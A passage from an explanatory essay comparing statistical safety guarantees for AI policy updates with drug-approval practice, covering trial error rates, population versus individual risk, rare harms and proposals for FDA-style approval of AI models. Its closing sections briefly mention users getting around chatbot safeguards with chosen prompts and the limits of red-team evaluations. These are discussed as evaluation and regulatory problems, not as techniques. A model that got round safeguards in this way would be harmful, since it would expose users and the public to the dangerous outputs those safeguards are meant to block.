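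At a rate of 5%, about five of every 100 accepted updates would be unsafe. That may be tolerable for advertisements but not for robots that can injure people. Waudby-Smith and colleagues mention that their methods can also control the false discovery rate when the evidence about different policies is dependent, as it is when all the policies are evaluated on the same logs.

### When old data no longer describe the present

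Each of these corrections accounts for bad luck in the data but not for changes in the environment. Theocharous and colleagues list safe deployment and changing environments as separate challenges, and note that trends and seasons constantly affect marketing.

In the earlier importance sampling example, the candidate's estimated injury rate was 0.0008. Suppose the company then rearranges its shelves, which doubles every injury rate, so the candidate's true rate is now 0.0016. If 90% of the logs come from before the change, the weighted estimate will be around 0.00088. As the company collects more data in this proportion, the upper bound approaches 0.00088 rather than the true rate, so it eventually falls below 0.001 and the unsafe candidate passes.

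Waudby-Smith and colleagues also give confidence sequences for policies whose value changes over time, but these cover the average over the recorded period. In the example, that average is about 0.00088, while the current value is 0.0016. Their interpretation also requires that earlier actions didn't cause the change. This condition would fail if workers became careless because the robot had been slowing down for them. Molitor's method assumes that each policy's value stays constant, which may fail if people get tired of seeing the same message.

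Some recent methods set an explicit limit on how much conditions can change. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory policies, includes a margin for the largest expected mismatch between replayed data and actual deployment. If the warehouse company were sure that changing conditions could add at most 0.0003 to the injury rate, it could require an upper bound of 0.0007 instead of 0.001. It would need evidence from outside the old logs to justify the 0.0003 limit, and the real increase in this example was 0.0008, which exceeds it.

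*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a betting test to certify when a language model may act. Its guarantee against false certification holds only if the range of safe settings doesn't shrink during each period of use. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead collects new data and recalibrates after every policy update.

Using only recent data is also a problem because it leaves fewer shifts to test on. If the company discards the data from before it moved the shelves, it has 1,000 shifts left, too few to pass the exact test even if no one was injured.

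## What do drug approvals show about population guarantees and individual risk?

Drug approvals show that good evidence about a population can leave the risk to each person in it largely unknown. A trial can establish, with a small chance of error, that a drug helps on average. It can't show which patients would have done better without the drug, and it often misses harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore rely on labels, monitoring and withdrawal as well as trial results.

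### Two kinds of chance in a drug trial

In a confirmatory trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or a comparison treatment and test whether the results differ on average. The average treatment effect is the average outcome with the drug minus the average outcome without it. Like a policy's expected cost, it averages over individual outcomes.

The significance level limits the probability that an ineffective drug passes the test. This probability reflects chance in which patients joined the trial and which of them got the drug, so the significance level corresponds to δ.

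US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on trial statistics says the probability of a Type I error, finding an effect that doesn't exist, is conventionally set at 5% or less, and that of a Type II error, missing an effect that does exist, at 10% to 20%. The Seldonian constraint has no equivalent of the second limit, because it doesn't limit how often an algorithm may return No Solution Found. A drug company can enroll enough patients to keep Type II errors rare, but an algorithm is usually limited to existing logs.

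The 5% normally covers errors in both directions, so a worthless drug looks beneficial in 2.5% of trials, or 250 in 10,000. If the FDA requires two independent trials, the chance that a worthless drug looks beneficial in both is 0.025², or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026) give these numbers in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, which announces that the FDA will now ask for only one trial by default, plus confirmatory evidence such as research on how the drug works. They argue that two trials matter most when companies test inert substances, and they think modern biology makes such tests less common.

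This argument is about the share of bad candidates, which also determines how many returned policies are unsafe. If one tested drug in ten is inert and trials have 90% power, about 0.3% of drugs approved after a single trial are inert. If nine in ten are inert, the figure is 20%, and a second trial would cut it to 0.7%. So the new default is safe only if the confirmatory evidence screens out inert drugs. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The agency has since explained the one-trial route in a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*.

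Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. This "noninferiority" claim has the same form as safe policy improvement, with the margin in the role of ζ. The FDA expects companies to set the margin in advance and justify it clinically. The margin in the SPIBB example, 181 for returns between 0 and 1, would not meet that standard. The FDA also warns that noninferiority is easier to show in a careless trial, because two different drugs will look alike if, for instance, many patients stop taking their medicine.

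### From 0 to 40%

Suppose 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, but that doesn't tell us how many patients would have recovered only without it. All three columns in this table fit the trial's results:

| Patients who would recover | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| with or without the drug | 50% | 30% | 10% |
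| only with the drug | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| only without the drug | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| in neither case | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Write p₁ for the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ for the rate without it. The share of patients whom the drug prevents from recovering lies between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Here that is 0 to 40%. The upper limit is 40% because anyone harmed in this way must be among the 40% who don't recover with the drug.

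In a parallel-group trial, each patient gets only one of the treatments, so nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other. The drug group shows a 60% recovery rate and the comparison group shows 50%, whichever column is true. A trial with a million patients would measure those two rates more precisely, but the share of patients who would recover only under the comparison treatment could still be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

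Information about the patients can narrow this range. Suppose half of them carry a gene variant. Among carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among the others, 30% recover with it and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but the formula now gives a range of 0 to 10% for carriers and 30% to 60% for the others, which averages to 15% to 35% of all patients. The trial also shows that non-carriers recover more often without the drug.

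The same formula applies when a company replaces one policy with another. The candidate warehouse policy had an estimated injury rate of 0.0008 per shift, compared with 0.0024 for the existing one, so the share of shifts on which the switch causes an injury is between 0 and 0.0008. If a new policy's rate of harm is at most c, the share of episodes it turns from safe to harmful is also at most c, because that share can't exceed the policy's own rate of harm. A guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the old one gives no such limit unless someone has measured the old policy's rate of harm.

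### Can anyone measure an individual's response?

A drug that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60% may help every patient. In *Statistical Pitfalls of Personalized Medicine* (2018), the statistician Stephen Senn used headache trials to criticise the habit of concluding that such a drug works for only 10% of patients. Suppose a drug shortens every headache by a quarter. If half of untreated headaches end within two hours, about 60% of treated ones will (assuming their lengths follow an exponential distribution). Every patient benefits, although the proportion free of pain after two hours rises by only about ten percentage points.

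Senn also points out that the same person can respond differently on different occasions. If a drug works 60% of the time, it could work every time for 60% of patients or 60% of the time for every patient. Researchers can't tell which is true by treating each patient once.

The direct solution is to give each patient both treatments, several times each. The simplest version is a crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on each treatment, in random order, often with a break between them so that the first treatment can wear off. The FDA cautions that any lingering effect will bias the comparison, and that the disease should be chronic and stable. A crossover trial is impossible if the drug cures its patients or the outcome is death. Even where it is possible, a single crossover isn't enough, because the difference between two periods may be due to chance.

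The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement, which Kent, Paulus and colleagues published in 2020, has the more modest aim of helping researchers predict average effects for groups of similar patients. It discourages relying on comparisons of one characteristic at a time, such as men with women and then old with young, because these often produce false findings and ignore that patients differ in many ways at once. One approach it recommends is grouping patients by their predicted risk of a bad outcome.

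Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter and causes serious bleeding in 0.5% of patients. For people with a 20% risk of a heart attack, it prevents ten heart attacks for every case of bleeding. For people with a 1% risk, it causes two cases of bleeding for every heart attack it prevents. A doctor can use this difference to decide whom to treat without knowing how any one patient would respond.

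Senn and the PATH group agree more than they may seem to, since a prediction for a group is still an average. They differ mainly in how much they expect to gain from looking for differences between patients. Senn thinks researchers often assume without evidence that patients vary in their response, while the PATH group thinks that even a constant relative benefit can justify different decisions for different patients. The headache and bleeding examples are compatible with both positions.

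Detecting a difference in treatment effect between two equal-sized subgroups also takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size across the whole trial.

A safety constraint on a policy can hide the same kind of variation. If 1% of a warehouse's workers have a 10% risk of injury and the rest have none, the average risk is 0.001, which just meets the threshold. The company can add a separate constraint for each group of workers, but each constraint would need about 3,000 injury-free records of its own.

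### One patient, many days

The diabetes experiment in *Science* is closer to a study of one patient than to a drug trial, because its expected cost is an average over a single simulated person's days, not over a population. Thomas and colleagues suggest that such an algorithm could adjust a person's treatment only when it is highly confident that the change won't make low blood sugar more common for that person.

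A guarantee based on a patient's own data is more informative for that patient than a population average. If the algorithm were run separately on each patient's data, one misleading data set would affect only one patient, whereas one unlucky sample in a drug trial can lead to a wrong decision for everybody.

A new policy that is no worse on average across days could still cause low blood sugar on a day when the old one wouldn't have, as long as it prevents at least as much on other days. The logs can't show how often this happens, because they record each day under only one policy.

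If a company trained one policy on pooled records from many patients, the average would cover people as well as days. The guarantee would then be like a drug trial's, and a policy could pass while making some patients worse off every day.

### What can 1,500 patients reveal?

For rare harms, the size of a trial matters more than its significance level. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) contains the international guideline ICH E1, which covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. It expects companies to provide safety data on

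- about 1,500 patients in total, including those treated only briefly,

- 300 to 600 patients treated for six months, and

- at least 100 patients treated for a year.

If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year, which matches the rule of three. For the full 1,500, the same rule gives an upper bound of 0.2% for reactions that appear early.

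| True frequency of a harm | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in 1,500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. A harm that affects one in 10,000 had an 86% chance of affecting nobody in the trials, but if a million people then take the drug, it will affect about 100 of them.

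Trials can miss more common harms too, if the same illness often occurs without the drug. The best-known example is the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial testing whether it could prevent growths in the colon. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues published the results in 2005. Among 2,586 patients, 46 of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year.

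The difference is about one extra event a year for every 140 patients, which is not a rare harm by ICH standards. But in a group of 100 patients followed for a year, the average would be 1.5 events instead of 0.8, which is too small a difference to detect. The ICH guideline says that companies may need larger trials when a drug could make an already common illness more frequent. By the time Merck withdrew rofecoxib, more than 80 million people had taken it.

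### What regulators add to the statistics

If researchers check a trial's results early and stop when they look favorable, too many ineffective drugs will be approved, just as repeated safety tests pass too many unsafe policies. The FDA therefore advises companies to plan any interim analysis in advance and control the overall Type I error rate. One method it mentions, alpha spending, divides the permitted error among the analyses in the same way as δ spending.

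The FDA adds that stopping a trial early because a drug works should generally require more evidence than stopping because it is unsafe. Similarly, Seldonian algorithms require strong evidence to change a policy but none to keep the baseline.

For many trials, an independent committee reviews the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The researchers treating the patients don't see these results, because knowing them could affect whom they recruit. The Daedalus algorithm has no such separation, so its test results can affect the data it collects next.

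The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drugs after approval explains that a drug's benefits must outweigh its risks under the conditions on its label, given what people know at the time. It warns that soon after approval, many more people may take the drug, in settings unlike the trials. A label for the warehouse policy might list the layout, speed limit and staffing levels in the logs, since the guarantee covers only those conditions.

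Surveillance after approval partly makes up for small trials. According to the European Medicines Agency's document, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor drugs after they went on sale. Reports from doctors and patients are useful because they keep arriving after the trial ends. They can reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000, and the regulator can then change the label or remove the drug from the market. However, these reports have no significance level, and nobody knows exactly how many cases go unreported.

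Regulators make mistakes even with all these safeguards. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that, under the two-trial default, the FDA approved many products that later turned out to be unsafe or ineffective.

### An FDA for AI?

Several people have proposed requiring AI developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for such "approval regulation" for the most capable models and sets out steps governments should take before introducing it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, called for an approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to the Chinese news site IT之家, Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least the same requirement.

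The US government considered approving AI models the way it approves drugs, then officially dropped the idea. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the Trump administration's earlier approach as mostly promoting innovation and removing regulatory obstacles. That seemed about to change in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. On May 6, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future models should be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Technology companies and other officials objected, and by May 22, Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) described the plan as abandoned.

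President Trump's June 2 order asks developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Participation is voluntary, and Just Security argued that a compulsory system would need authority from an existing or new law.

Ten days later, however, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, which returned on July 1. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, and Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the policy applied to the whole industry. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary system that acts after the fact.

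This system lacks the features that make drug approval a statistical guarantee. The FDA publishes the error rates it expects and the kinds of trial it accepts. Without a public test and threshold, nobody outside the government can calculate how often the system would approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

A more formal system would still face objections. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that it is hard to define the product a regulator would approve, and that the possible harms are far less well understood than those of drugs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes clinical research as a useful but imperfect model. AI changes quickly, and researchers disagree more about what to measure than doctors do about whether a patient has recovered.

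Rare harms are a problem here too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without any harmful replies should change our beliefs. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful replies to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. If both rates are below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur finds such tests more useful for more common harms. If a harm would affect one prompt in 100, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%.

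The FDA doesn't always require drug-style evidence, either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the AI devices with FDA clearance or approval were linked to registered prospective trials. Many devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier one. Anyone proposing "FDA-style" approval of AI therefore needs to specify which FDA standards they mean.

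### Copies, updates and users

Drugs and language models also fail in different ways. Patients' bodies differ, so a reaction that affects one person in 10,000 tends to appear in scattered cases. Copies of a language model are identical, so if someone finds a prompt that makes one copy give dangerous instructions, it will probably work on all of them, and thousands of people can use it the same day. The harm rate measured before release may then be a poor predictor of the rate a week later. A company can switch off a model on its own servers faster than a drug maker can recall pills, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

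A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while a company may retrain a policy every week. Each new version is a different product and needs its own safety test, with its own share of δ. To handle such changes in medical devices, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has suggested giving a new device a provisional licence, like a learner driver's, and full approval only after the manufacturer has shown that it is safe in real use (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*). Monitoring would continue afterwards because an AI system's behaviour can drift.

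Conditions of use are also harder to control for a chatbot than for a drug. Doctors can prescribe a drug for a purpose that isn't on its label, but they usually know they are doing so. A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of approved uses, and its users can choose prompts to get around its safeguards.

Software is easier to study than a drug in one respect, though, because researchers can give two language models the same prompt and compare the replies, but they can't test two treatments separately on the same patient on the same day. In GPT-4's comparison of the two Llama models, for example, HC-RLHF did better overall but gave the more harmful reply on 29 of 100 prompts. A parallel-group trial would have shown only each model's average harm. Some of those 29 results could be due to chance, since a model's replies vary, but researchers can repeat each prompt as often as they like.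 This gives them the repeated crossover trial that Senn wanted, without lingering effects from the previous treatment.
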